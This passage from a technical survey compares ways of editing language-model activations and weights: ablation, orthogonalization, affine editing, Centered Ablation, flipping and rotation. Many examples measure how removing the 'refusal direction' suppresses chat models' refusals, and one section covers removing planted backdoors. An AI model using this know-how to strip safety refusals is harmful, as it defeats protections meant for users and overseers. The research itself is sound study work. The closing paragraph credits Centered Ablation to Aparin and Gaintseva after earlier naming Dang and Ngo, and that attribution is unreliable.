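The first layer has no MLP before it, but αv can be added through the embedding matrix instead. The model selects exactly one column of this matrix for each token, so adding αv to every column adds αv to every token. This makes the embedding matrix an exception to the rule that matrices can't store constants.

Many current models, including Llama, have no output biases, so storing the edit as a bias means adding a parameter that the standard model code may not support. A bias also acts at every token, so it can reproduce the all-token subtraction in the thirteen-model study but not an addition at selected positions, such as the final token of a prompt.

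### Affine edits in *WAQS*

The rules for matrices and biases are two halves of a more general one. An affine edit replaces x by Mx + c, where M is a matrix and c a constant vector. Ablation is the case M = P with c = 0, and addition is the case M = I with c = αv. If a linear layer computes x = Wh + b, then

M(Wh + b) + c = (MW)h + (Mb + c)

Storing MW as the new matrix and Mb + c as the new bias therefore reproduces the edit exactly.

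Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, use this rule to store an edit that adapts to its input. They train a quadratic probe, a classifier that scores an activation by

f(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + k

The boundary between high and low scores can then be curved, which a linear probe doesn't allow. To strengthen the trait, they move x in the direction that raises the score fastest, which is 2Ax + w. At strength α, the edited activation is

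x + α(2Ax + w) = (I + 2αA)x + αw

This push is affine, so the rule applies even though the push varies between activations. Zhu and Khalili also prove that if a smooth score isn't a polynomial of degree two or less, its push is not affine. Such a push has to stay in runtime code.

Zhu and Khalili tested whether the adaptation matters by freezing the push at its average over the training activations. They scored each edit on TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7B by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The adaptive edit scored 20.4%, the frozen one 13.5%, and an ordinary difference-in-means vector 18.8%. The gain over the frozen edit therefore comes from adapting the push to each activation, and storing the edit in the weights only removes the extra computation at runtime. The adaptive edit may also have made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, where its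 loss was 2.41, against 2.17 for the difference-in-means vector, though Zhu and Khalili describe the two as comparable.

The rule works at points where a linear layer produces the activation. On the residual stream, M would also have to act on the vector that the skip path carries forward, and Zhu and Khalili conclude that such edits generally have to remain at runtime. Addition and full ablation are exceptions because they satisfy Mx = x on the skip path, which a general quadratic edit does not. For addition, this holds because M is the identity, and for ablation, because the stream already has no component along r̂.

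### What a first-order equivalence guarantees

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive a looser equivalence that covers any weight change, including those from fine-tuning. They work with the type of MLP that most current models use. It applies two matrices to its input h, passes one result through a nonlinear function, multiplies the output entry by entry with the other result, and sends the product through an output matrix.

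A small shift Δh in the MLP's input can be compared with small changes to its matrices. For either of the first two matrices, the shift contributes WΔh where the weight change contributes ΔW·h, and the rest of the expression is the same. Changing the output matrix adds another term, which has no counterpart in a shift before the MLP but can be supplied by a shift after it.

"First-order" means that the derivation drops terms proportional to the square of the change. For example, suppose a block squares its input, and the input is 10. Raising the input by 0.1 increases the output by 2.01, and the first-order estimate is 2. Raising it by 5 increases the output by 125, but the estimate is only 100. The equivalence is therefore informative about small edits, but much less so about subtracting a full difference-in-means vector.

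A fixed steering vector generally can't reproduce a fixed weight change ΔW. The shift that imitates ΔW depends on ΔW·h, which varies with the input, so a vector that is right for one input can be wrong for another. Adila and colleagues therefore train shifts that are functions of the activation.

Some differences between runtime and weight edits remain however small the edit is. Changing an MLP's output matrix rescales what the MLP adds but leaves the skip path alone, while steering after the block changes the sum of the two. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a block whose MLP returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. With the skip path included, the block turns 3 into 6 and leaves −3 unchanged. A weight edit that silences the MLP gives 3 and −3. Halving the block's output instead gives 3 and −1.5, and no single multiplier matches the weight edit on both inputs.

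In their experiments, steering after each block trained only 0.04% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and came within 0.2% to 0.9% of its accuracy, on average across tasks and models. This is a strong practical result, but it doesn't show that the two methods produce the same function. Two models can answer the same share of questions correctly and still have quite different side effects.

### Removing a planted behavior

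Orthogonalization can also protect a model by removing backdoors, which are behaviors that an attacker plants during training and that appear only when the input contains a hidden trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) use it this way in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, assuming the defender has already identified the trigger. At each layer, they take the difference in means between triggered and ordinary responses, then make it perpendicular to the ordinary mean so that ordinary responses have an average projection of zero onto it.

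They tested two models of about 4 billion parameters, with six backdoors each. The planted response had appeared on about 99% of triggered prompts. After the edit, it appeared on 1.7% in Gemma 3 and 5.0% in Qwen3. The average costs were small:

| Side effect | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on ordinary prompts | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Relative loss on capability tests | 0.48% | 0.72% |
| Change in harmful responses | +3.95 points | −3.74 points |

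The values in the last row varied widely between backdoors, especially in Qwen3. Four fine-tuning defences shifted the models' predictions much more, with KL divergences between 0.38 and 0.73. But three of the four slightly improved the capability scores, so the ranking of these methods by side effects depends on the measure.

This edit uses a different direction at each layer and by default covers only layers 12 to 34. It therefore meets neither of the proof's requirements and is not equivalent to an ordinary directional ablation at runtime. The evidence that it does little damage to the model comes from measuring the edited models directly, so it doesn't depend on that equivalence.

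Kim and colleagues also varied parts of the method on one backdoor in Gemma 3. Extending the edit to all 34 layers raised the capability loss from 0.21% to 4.05% and the KL divergence from 0.05 to 0.22. Both versions were stored in the weights, so the extra damage came from editing more layers, and perhaps from poorly estimated directions in the early layers, where the trigger leaves a weaker signal.

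In another variant, they removed the backdoor direction without protecting the directions involved in refusal. Harmful responses then rose by 14.0 points instead of 5.8. The KL divergence on ordinary prompts was almost the same, at 0.04 against 0.05, so that measure alone would not have revealed the difference.

### Storage and side effects

Sun and colleagues turn steering vectors, of the kind people add at runtime, into separate weight edits for individual attention heads and MLP neurons. At matched performance on other tasks, this beat the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness. The gain may not come from storing the edit in the weights, because the method also edits each component separately.

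But their conversion also changes the operation from a constant addition to a selective rescaling. For a component with output matrix W and steering direction v̂, the edit is a multiple of v̂v̂ᵀW, the same matrix that orthogonalization subtracts. The edit weakens what the component already writes along v̂ if the multiple is negative and strengthens it if positive. The multiple differs between components and is zero for many. Either the rescaling or the selectivity could explain the improvement.

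When the equality holds, storage by itself can't cause any difference in side effects. The runtime and stored versions compute the same function, so they have the same loss, KL divergence and benchmark scores on every input, apart from small rounding errors in the arithmetic. If a researcher finds that runtime ablation and orthogonalization along the same direction do different amounts of damage, the likely explanation is a mismatch in what they cover, such as a forgotten bias or a learned gain. (Later training is a separate matter.)

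In the thirteen chat models, the gap in loss between removing the direction and subtracting it can't be explained by the fact that the first edit was made in the weights and the second at runtime. A fully matching runtime ablation would have raised the loss exactly as much as the orthogonalized weights did, and moving the subtraction into a bias would not have changed its loss. The gap must come from other differences between the two edits.

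## Why setting a direction to zero can make a model incoherent

In the thirteen chat models, removing the refusal direction barely changed how well they predicted their own text. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, tried the same operation on a model with a different architecture, and its output turned into digits, punctuation and fragments of words.

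The model was Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. RWKV is a recurrent architecture that reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size state instead of using attention. It still has a residual stream, so the ablation formula applies unchanged. After inspecting the activations by hand, the researchers concluded that ablation was too strong an intervention in this model, though not in Llama 2.

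One explanation is that ablation relies on a projection of zero meaning that the trait is absent, but nothing in a model's training makes this true. Most behaviors are present to some degree in ordinary text, and typical activations often lie far from the origin, so an activation with a projection of zero may be unlike anything the later layers have processed before.

### An example with neutral inputs at 12

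Suppose the flat sentences of the sentiment example project at 12 instead of 2, and the enthusiastic reviews at 20 instead of 10. The difference-in-means vector is still 8r̂, but the edits now have quite different effects:

| Edit | Flat sentences | Enthusiastic reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 20 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting 8r̂ | 4 | 12 |
| Replacing the projection with 12 | 12 | 12 |

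Ablation moves the neutral inputs by 12 and subtraction moves them by 8, so ablation has the larger side effects here, the reverse of the usual ranking. Ablation also moves the reviews by 20, although a move of 8 would have been enough to make them look like ordinary text.

The difference-in-means vector can't reveal this problem, because subtracting one mean from the other cancels whatever the two groups share. The vector is the same whether the groups' mean projections are 2 and 10 or 12 and 20. To check for the problem, a researcher has to compute the projection of the neutral mean, which takes one extra line of code.

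### Affine editing

The last row of the table is the repair that Marshall and colleagues propose, affine concept editing. Let μ be the mean activation on neutral inputs and v the difference-in-means vector. The edit is

x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) + r̂(r̂ᵀμ) + αv

The second term removes the activation's own component along the direction, and the third replaces it with the average neutral component. For every input, the resulting component equals the neutral average (12 in the example) when α = 0 and the trait average (20) when α = 1.

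Ablation and addition each keep only some of these terms:

| Edit | Deletes own component | Restores neutral component | Adds a multiple of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | No | No | Yes |
| Directional ablation | Yes | No | No |
| Ablation, then addition | Yes | No | Yes |
| Affine editing | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless α = 0 |

In the example, if the neutral component is left out, ablating and then adding the full vector puts every input at 8. This is below the usual 12 for flat sentences, even though the edit was supposed to make the text enthusiastic.

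Affine editing leaves neutral inputs unchanged only on average. It moves every sentence to the neutral mean along the direction, here 12, so a sentence at 9 moves up by 3 and one at 15 moves down by 3. This erases any difference along that direction between a mildly approving sentence and a mildly critical one. Subtracting the same vector from both would have kept the difference.

Ablation and affine editing with α = 0 remove the same information, since their results differ by the same constant for every input. If only one of them makes a model incoherent when both have the same coverage, the cause must be the value that edit gives the activations along the direction.

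In the RWKV model, affine editing did produce coherent text. Marshall and colleagues show a pair of outputs for only one prompt, so their example establishes that the failure can happen but not how often. They applied affine editing at one layer near the middle of the model, whereas the ablation method they were replicating covers every layer. If their ablation run also covered every layer, the number of layers edited may explain part of the difference in coherence. They also found that affine editing can produce nonsense when applied at a badly chosen layer, so a sensible reference point does not guarantee coherence.

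Their broader tests checked, in ten models, whether α determined refusal regardless of the prompt. It did so more consistently with affine editing than with plain addition. In Llama 3 8B, the best settings were α = −0.5 and 1.5, slightly outside the values expected from the formula. These tests measure control over refusal and provide little evidence about side effects.

An edit that restores a neutral component can still be stored in the weights. Suppose the neutral average along r̂ is 12 after one write to the stream and 15 after the next. Orthogonalizing the second matrix and adding a bias of 3r̂ to its output keeps every input's component along r̂ at the current average. By the same induction as for full ablation, this is exact as long as every layer uses the same direction and every token uses the same average.

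### Ablation after the last layer

The affine account explains RWKV's failure but doesn't predict which other models will fail. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) makes such predictions by restricting ablation to the residual stream after the last layer, where only two steps remain. A normalization divides the activation by its size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. An output matrix then converts the result into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

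Let ℓ(x) be the list of scores for an activation x with n entries. After ablation, the scores are

ℓ(x') = τ [ℓ(x) − √n · κ · f]

Here κ, which Dang and Ngo call the gate, is the cosine similarity between x and r̂. The footprint f is the vector that the gains and the output matrix produce from r̂, so it is the same for every input. The number τ is 1/√(1 − κ²).

The gains and the output matrix are linear, so subtracting r̂(r̂ᵀx) from the activation subtracts (r̂ᵀx)f from the scores. The normalization divides by the activation's length, which turns r̂ᵀx into κ, and the factor √n appears because the normalization uses a root mean square. Ablation also shortens the activation, and τ corrects for that. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which token scores highest, so for a model that always picks the highest-scoring token, ablation amounts to adding a fixed list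 of bonuses and penalties scaled by κ.

For example, suppose n is 2,500, so √n is 50. One token has a score of 10 and a footprint entry of 0.5, and another has a score of 9 and a footprint entry of −0.5. With κ = 0.01, their scores before scaling become 9.75 and 9.25, so the first token still has the higher score. With κ = 0.04, they become 9 and 10, so the second token does.

Dang and Ngo tested the formula on eight chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, again using refusal as the trait. The formula correctly predicted the edited model's first token on 96.1% of prompts.

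### Why some models barely respond and others collapse

Ablation leaves an input unaffected only if κ is zero, but κ is often nonzero for ordinary text. Activations after the last layer cluster around a shared direction, far from the origin. If r̂ overlaps with the neutral mean, neutral inputs all tend to have a nonzero κ. The overlap, ω, is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between r̂ and the neutral mean.

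Four of the models show how much the location of zero matters:

| Model | Overlap ω | Average gate, neutral inputs | Average gate, trait inputs | First tokens changed on trait inputs | Degenerate answers on trait inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.53 | 89% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | −0.21 | 0.43 | 46% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | −0.28 | 0.32 | 8% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 98% | 50% |

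In Qwen2.5-7B, neutral inputs lie near zero, so ablation works as intended. In Gemma-2-9B, both groups lie well above zero, as in the 12-and-20 example, so ablation overshoots. In Llama-3.2-3B, zero falls almost midway between the groups. Ablation lowers the trait inputs to zero and raises the neutral ones to meet them, so the trait inputs stop well short of where ordinary text lies.

Dang and Ngo explain the weak response slightly differently. They argue that because r̂ has length one, any part of it that points along the neutral mean can't help separate the groups. But by their formula, an overlap of 0.44 reduces the separation by only about 10%, while their correction raises the average gate on trait inputs from 0.32 to 0.58. Most of the shortfall in Llama-3.2-3B therefore seems to come from where zero lies.

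For collapse, they compare the spread of the bonuses and penalties with the spread of the model's own scores:

β = √n · |κ| · σ_f / σ_ℓ

The two σ's are the standard deviations of f and ℓ(x) across the vocabulary. When β is well below 1, the edit only reorders tokens whose scores were already close. At around 1 or above, the same few tokens tend to rank highest at every step, whatever the text is about. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, began repeating the word "Here". The researchers counted an answer as degenerate if a standard compression program could shrink it to less than a fifth of its size.

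They estimated three versions of the edit six times in each of the eight models, which gives 144 combinations. Only ordinary ablation in Gemma-2-9B had an average β above 1 on trait inputs, at 1.03. Those six combinations had a mean collapse rate of 50%, compared with 0.6% for the other 138. The difference is large, but it comes from a single model.

The threshold is also less sharp than it looks. In Gemma-2-9B, 1% of answers collapsed at half strength, 20% at three quarters of full strength, and 83% at one and a quarter times full strength. At three quarters, β would be only about 0.77. Because β is an average, it can be below 1 while some individual inputs are above 1, so it is probably better read as a warning than as a safe limit.

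### Correcting the direction or the reference point

Centered Ablation changes the direction instead of adding a constant. With μ̂ the neutral mean scaled to length one, the new direction is

r̂_c = (r̂ − μ̂(μ̂ᵀr̂)) / √(1 − ω²)

This takes out the part of r̂ that lies along the neutral mean and restores the length to one. Ordinary ablation along r̂_c then leaves the neutral mean where it was. (Strictly, Dang and Ngo average the activations after scaling them to a common size, which made almost no difference to the direction in the models they checked.)

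A second dimension shows how Centered Ablation differs from affine editing. Let the neutral mean be (12, 16), the trait mean (20, 16) and r̂ = (1, 0). Then μ̂ is (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6 and r̂_c is (0.8, −0.6). Affine editing moves the trait mean to the neutral mean, (12, 16). Centered Ablation moves it to (14.88, 19.84), which points the same way as the neutral mean but is longer. After the last layer, the extra length doesn't matter because the normalization divides it out.

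The two corrections affect individual neutral inputs differently. An activation of (15, 20) points in the same direction as the neutral mean but is longer, so the unedited model gives both the same scores. Centered Ablation leaves this activation unchanged because the component it removes is 15 × 0.8 − 20 × 0.6 = 0. Affine editing moves it to (12, 20), which changes its direction and therefore the scores. The more the ablated direction overlaps with the neutral mean, the more affine editing should disturb neutral inputs that differ mainly in length.

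To measure this disturbance, the researchers compared answers to 100 ordinary instructions with those of the unedited model and counted an answer as rewritten if less than half of its text matched, by a standard similarity score. These are the four models with the largest overlaps:

| Model | Ordinary ablation | Affine editing | Centered Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.5% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
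| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8% | 72.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 71.7% | 25.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.2% | 72.2% | 32.8% |

Centered Ablation rewrote a smaller share of answers than ordinary ablation in these models, by 12 to 40 percentage points. In the four Qwen models, whose overlaps are small, the difference was at most 5 points. Both corrections reduced collapse in Gemma-2-9B from 50% to about 1%. Affine editing suppressed the behavior somewhat more strongly in three of the eight models, so its extra rewriting partly reflects a larger effect.

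Affine editing did worse than ordinary ablation on ordinary answers in both Llama models, even though it is meant to leave neutral inputs in place. One likely reason is that the researchers measured the neutral mean at the end of the prompt but applied the edit throughout the answer. On generated tokens, this mean was off by about 0.2 on the cosine scale in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Measuring it on generated tokens instead made affine editing far more selective in Llama-3.1-8B, although Centered Ablation remained better.

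An edit can change a model's answers without making them worse. When another language model compared answers from the edited and unedited models, it usually rated them as tied, and only affine editing in Gemma-2-9B clearly lost more comparisons than it won. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.7 points under any version of the edit, including ordinary ablation in Gemma-2-2B, which rewrote nearly nine out of ten answers.

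The choice of which mean to remove also matters. *Reflection Steering* (2026) applies a similar correction to reflection, reasoning models' habit of stopping to recheck their work. It takes a difference-in-means direction and projects the pooled mean of reflective and non-reflective activations out of it, to avoid removing reasoning that both groups share. It then removes a bounded amount of the remaining direction at selected layers.

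Dang and Ngo tried the pooled mean after the last layer and found that it ruined the edit. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the edit then changed at most 7% of first tokens on trait inputs, by their formula. This may be because, when a direction is perpendicular to the average of two group means, those means have equal and opposite projections onto it, so zero lies exactly halfway between them. Zero is also nearly halfway for the uncorrected direction in Llama-3.2-3B. This may matter less at the layers that *Reflection Steering* edits, which are not directly followed by normalization and an output matrix.

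### From the last layer to every layer

The exact formula holds only because the normalization and the output matrix are the only steps after the edit. When ablation covers every layer, later attention and MLP blocks process the edited activations nonlinearly, so Dang and Ngo make no claim about ablation at earlier layers, or about addition. They also apply affine editing at the last layer, so its poor results in the Llama models aren't evidence against the mid-layer edit that Marshall and colleagues tested.

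Part of the algebra carries over. These models normalize the stream before each block, so an ablation just before a block shifts its normalized input by an amount that depends on the gate there. The ablation has no effect on a neutral input whose gate is zero at that point. But no general formula gives the effect of a shifted input on the rest of the model. With full coverage, each ablation removes only what the model has written along r̂ since the previous ablation, so the gates differ from those in an unedited run.

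The overlap at the last layer may therefore be a poor guide to the damage from full ablation. The three Qwen2.5 models had some of the smallest overlaps in the study, between 0.02 and 0.13, yet Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating most candidate directions in this family caused side effects that were too large. Those candidates came from other layers, so the two results don't conflict, but a small overlap after the last layer doesn't mean that directions from other layers are safe to ablate.

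Ablation after the last layer is also too weak to control some behaviors. Dang and Ngo repeated their procedure for four emotions in short stories: happiness, sadness, anger and fear. The footprints made sense. For example, the direction for happiness was tied to words such as "joyful" and "delighted". But at full strength, the share of stories that a judge assigned to the intended emotion moved by only 2.9 points on average. At three times that strength, Centered Ablation removed 60% of the emotional words but lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points. It also rewrote more than half of the unrelated answers.

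Refusal often depends on the first few words of an answer, whereas a story can stay sad without the word "sad". An edit that only adjusts word scores can't change what earlier layers have computed about a character's situation. Edits at earlier layers can, so they may control behaviors like writing sad stories better, but we can't calculate their side effects exactly.

### Flipping instead of zeroing

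Another alternative is to reverse a component instead of deleting it. For a single direction, the formula is

x' = x − 2r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Flipping the sign of a projection turns 5 into −5. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared flipping with difference-in-means ablation and addition in five open chat models. They found several directions with iterative nullspace projection, the repeated-classifier method from *Null It Out*, and flipped them all at once. They also tested the ordinary version, which sets them all to zero.

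Flipping the directions suppressed refusal about as well as difference-in-means ablation, but zeroing them was consistently less effective. Zeroing left the activations between the two groups, while flipping moved them into the opposite group. Rocchetti and Ferrara take this as a sign that the model represents the absence of a concept differently from the concept's opposite.

A simpler explanation is that zero happened to lie between the groups along these directions. If neutral inputs project at −4 and trait inputs at 4, zeroing moves both groups to the midpoint and flipping swaps them. Flipping reflects projections around zero, so it doesn't help when zero is badly placed. In the 12-and-20 example, it would move the groups to −12 and −20, even further from ordinary text than ablation moves them.

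The side effects of flipping seem to depend heavily on how many directions it covers. In an earlier, preliminary write-up, *Removing refusal in LLMs*, Rocchetti (2026) reported that flipping sharply raised perplexity in small Gemma and Qwen models and made Gemma repeat itself. She suspected that the method was capturing directions unrelated to refusal. The later comparison supports this, since flipping only the leading directions preserved most of the suppression and kept perplexity close to the unedited model's. All the models in the earlier write-up had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

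Flipping could also use a better pivot. Reflecting around 16, the midpoint of the groups in the example, would move the reviews from 20 to 12, where ordinary text lies. But it would also move the flat sentences from 12 to 20, so they would sound enthusiastic.

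## How adding, removing and rotating change the length of an activation

Flipping the sign of a component changes an activation's direction but not its length, since 5 and −5 contribute equally to the length. Ablation and addition usually change the length. Some researchers blame this change for incoherent output and prefer to rotate activations, which keeps the length fixed. Experiments only partly support this explanation, and the effect of changing the length seems to depend on whether the edit comes before or after a normalization.

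### The length after each edit

Let p be the projection r̂ᵀx, and let q be the length of everything in x that is perpendicular to r̂. By Pythagoras, ‖x‖² = p² + q². Ablation sets p to zero and leaves q alone, so

‖x'‖² = ‖x‖² − (r̂ᵀx)²

A square can't be negative, so ablation never lengthens the activation at the point of the edit. Adding α units along r̂ turns p into p + α, which gives

‖x'‖² = ‖x‖² + 2α(r̂ᵀx) + α²

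Addition can therefore lengthen or shorten the activation. It shortens the activation only when α has the opposite sign to p and is less than twice its size. The activation is shortest at α = −p, which is the same as ablation. Past that point, the component along the direction changes sign and the activation gets longer again.

As an example, take an activation with 20 units of other content and a projection of 2:

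| Edit | Projection | Length | Other content's share of the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 20.10 | 0.995 |
| Ablation | 0 | 20.00 | 1.000 |
| Subtracting 4 | −2 | 20.10 | 0.995 |
| Subtracting 8 | −6 | 20.88 | 0.958 |
| Adding 8 | 10 | 22.36 | 0.894 |
| Adding 80 | 82 | 84.40 | 0.237 |

The share is q divided by the length of the whole vector. An addition as large as 80 could come from adding the difference-in-means vector from the sentiment example, which is 8 units long, to the stream at each of ten layers.

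Ablation cannot lengthen the activation it edits, but later layers then read a different input and may write more than they otherwise would. Orthogonalizing the weights of a single layer can lengthen the activation. Suppose the residual stream has a component of 3 along r̂ and the next layer would have written −3, cancelling it. Orthogonalizing only that layer prevents the cancellation, so the stream ends up longer than it would have been without the edit.

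### What normalization does with the length

Most current models normalize the stream before each attention or MLP block reads it. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, give the usual formula, which for an activation x with n entries and a list of learned gains g is

x̄ = (x / RMS(x)) ⊙ g

RMS(x) is the root mean square of the n entries of x, which equals ‖x‖/√n, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Normalization gives every activation length √n before the gains are applied, whatever its length in the residual stream. Doubling an activation therefore doesn't change the next block's normalized input.

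A large addition still shrinks the other content once the activation is normalized. In the example, adding 80 leaves the 20 units unchanged in the stream, but the normalization divides them by a length of 84.4 instead of 20.1, so the next block receives all the information unrelated to the trait at about a quarter of its usual size. With ablation, normalization enlarges the other content by half a percent.

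The length also matters because a block's output goes back into the stream, which keeps its original scale. Suppose an edit multiplies the activation of every token by β. The next block reads the same normalized input as before, so it writes the same output w, and the stream becomes

βx + w = β(x + w/β)

The same reasoning applies at each later block, and the last normalization removes the factor β. Ignoring a tiny constant that models add to avoid dividing by zero, multiplying the stream by β is therefore equivalent to dividing the output of every later block by β. Later layers thus have less influence on the model's output when the activation is lengthened and more when it is shortened.

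### Ablation and addition as rotations

Vu and Nguyen conclude from the normalization formula that direction matters more than length, and they propose rotating activations instead of adding to them. They note that ablation and addition are both special cases of rotation if the length stays fixed. Ablation rotates the activation until it is at 90 degrees to r̂, and addition rotates it toward or away from r̂ by less than 180 degrees.

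In the example, the unedited activation is at about 84 degrees to r̂. Ablation turns it by 6 degrees, and adding 80r̂ turns it by 71, to within 14 degrees of r̂. Edits are easier to compare by angle than by strength, because how far a fixed α turns an activation depends on the activation's length. Vu and Nguyen show that activations in Qwen2.5-7B grow longer through the layers, so the same vector turns a late activation less than an early one.

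But their own method differs from ablation at 90 degrees. It rotates within a fixed plane spanned by r̂ and a second axis, which they compute from the difference-in-means vectors of all the layers. It turns the part of the activation in this plane to a chosen angle without changing that part's length. If the in-plane part is (3, 4), with 3 along r̂, ablation gives (0, 4) and rotation to 90 degrees gives (0, 5). Both remove the component along r̂, but the rotation also increases the component along the second axis.

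They also apply the rotation after each normalization, to the activation a block is about to read. An edit there doesn't change the stream directly, so it affects later layers only through the outputs of the blocks that read it. A change in length would be more harmful there because no normalization corrects it before the block reads the activation. If every activation entering an attention part became 1.4 times as long, the scores that decide which earlier tokens to attend to would roughly double, since each score multiplies two activations together. Keeping the length fixed is therefore a sensible precaution there, but this doesn't show that an edit to the stream needs it too.

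### Six edits matched by angle

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested the stream directly. They used seven models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, and four datasets: one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each model and dataset, they computed one difference-in-means direction from 256 pairs of examples and used it for every method. They edited the stream at every token, at a single layer three quarters of the way through the model.

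They first tested whether the length of an activation carries information about the trait. They trained linear probes on the raw activations, on the same activations scaled to length one, and on the lengths alone. Scaling changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset, and the length-only probes scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance. For these traits, at least, the information is therefore almost entirely in the direction of the activation. For example, on one sentiment dataset, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on raw activations, 92.4% on scaled ones and 53.4% on lengths.

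They then compared six edits that move activations toward the trait. The target for each edit was a value of γ, the cosine similarity between the edited activation and r̂:

| Edit | Keeps each token's length | Brings every token to the same γ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | No | No |
| Addition, then restoring the length | Yes | No |
| Addition with a strength computed for each token | No | Yes |
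| Rotation to a target angle | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed amount | Yes | No |
| Rotation to a target angle, then scaling by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

For edits that affect tokens unequally, the researchers tuned the strength until the average γ matched the target. The thirteen-model comparison did not include this step.

The third and fourth edits isolate the effect of length, because they leave each activation pointing in exactly the same direction. To reach γ, the addition needs a strength of

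α = qγ/√(1 − γ²) − p

and the edited activation has length q/√(1 − γ²). In the example, reaching γ = 0.7 takes an addition of 17.6, which lengthens the activation from 20.1 to 28. The rotation keeps the length at 20.1, but to do so it has to shrink the other content from 20 units to 14.4.

At low strengths, rotation and addition performed about equally. At high strengths, rotation raised perplexity far more than addition did and lost more accuracy on 300 MMLU questions. Both changed the intended behavior by similar amounts on average, though results varied between models and datasets. Keeping the length fixed therefore did more damage than letting it grow, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for rotation.

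The last edit in the table tests the length on its own. With the angle fixed, the researchers multiplied the activation by β and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, as a multiple of the unedited model's:

| Target γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

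At γ = 0.7, increasing the length by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and this was the best of the four settings in all 70 test runs. The intended effect changed by at most 2.5 percentage points across the values of β. The 70-billion-parameter model was more fragile, with perplexity at 453 times its usual level for β = 1, but increasing the length also helped there, lowering perplexity to 282 times its usual level.

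A model whose perplexity is 83.5 times the usual level is still badly broken, so the largest benefit from extra length comes at a strength that nobody would use. The intended effect has also passed its peak at that strength. With β = 1, task scores improved by 6.0 points at γ = 0.3, 6.7 at γ = 0.5 and only 3.5 at γ = 0.7. A user would probably choose a γ near 0.3, which gives most of the improvement with a 71% rise in perplexity. At that strength, increasing the length lowers perplexity by only about 1%, so choosing the right angle matters far more than choosing the right length.

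### Why the extra length helps

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's length limits how much information it can hold. A strong edit that adds the trait while keeping the original length would then leave less room for other information, and letting the activation grow longer would make more room.

This is hard to reconcile with the normalization. Scaling by β enlarges the trait and the other content equally, so their shares stay the same and the next block receives the same normalized input for every β. The only remaining effect is that a longer activation weakens the later layers. With β = 1.2, the last quarter of the model contributes about 17% less.

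A simpler explanation may therefore be that the later layers produce poor outputs when given a strongly edited activation, and that a longer stream reduces the effect of those outputs. This would also explain the first row of the table. At γ = 0.1 the edit barely disturbs the model, so the later layers' outputs are still useful, and weakening them makes perplexity slightly worse. Aparin and Gaintseva didn't test this explanation, but scaling down the later layers' outputs directly would.

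One of their results fits neither explanation neatly. Plain addition and addition with the length restored also differ only in length, yet they behaved very similarly at every strength. Rotation by a fixed amount and addition with the length restored both keep the length fixed, but rotation had much higher perplexity at large strengths. The researchers conclude that it matters how an edit distributes its effect over the tokens.

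The length of the first token's activation may be part of the reason. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt has an unusually long activation, so adding a fixed vector hardly rotates it. Edits that rotate every token's activation to the same angle, or by the same amount, rotate this one fully despite its length. Later tokens often attend heavily to the first one, so rotating its activation could do widespread damage.

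The spread of activation lengths also differs between models. Across prompts, the standard deviation of the length of the last token's activation was 6% to 9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. Adding a fixed vector therefore turns some of Gemma's activations much further than others. Even in Gemma, the length carried no usable information about the traits.

### Where ablation fits in the matched study

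The formula for the matched addition reduces to ablation at γ = 0, where α = −p removes the component exactly. But Aparin and Gaintseva tested only γ from 0.1 to 0.7, at one layer. They did not test ablation at every layer or any edit to the weights, so their ranking of methods doesn't transfer directly to directional ablation or weight orthogonalization.

Length may matter less for ablation, because the advantage of extra length appeared only after large turns, and ablation usually turns the activation only slightly. In the example, it shortens the activation from 20.1 to 20, so restoring the length would make almost no difference.

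The exception is an activation with a large component along r̂. In Gemma-2-9B, the average cosine similarity between trait inputs and the refusal direction after the last layer was 0.68. Removing a component of that size shortens an activation by about 27%, and restoring the original length would enlarge everything else in it by 36%. These figures apply to ablation at that one layer, not to full coverage.

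### The claim that preserving length is essential

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) calls norm preservation essential, the opposite of what Aparin and Gaintseva conclude in their work on Centered Ablation. It argues that the formula in *Angular Steering* fails to preserve length, and replaces it with a standard rotation matrix. It also rotates only at layers where the two groups' average projections have opposite signs.

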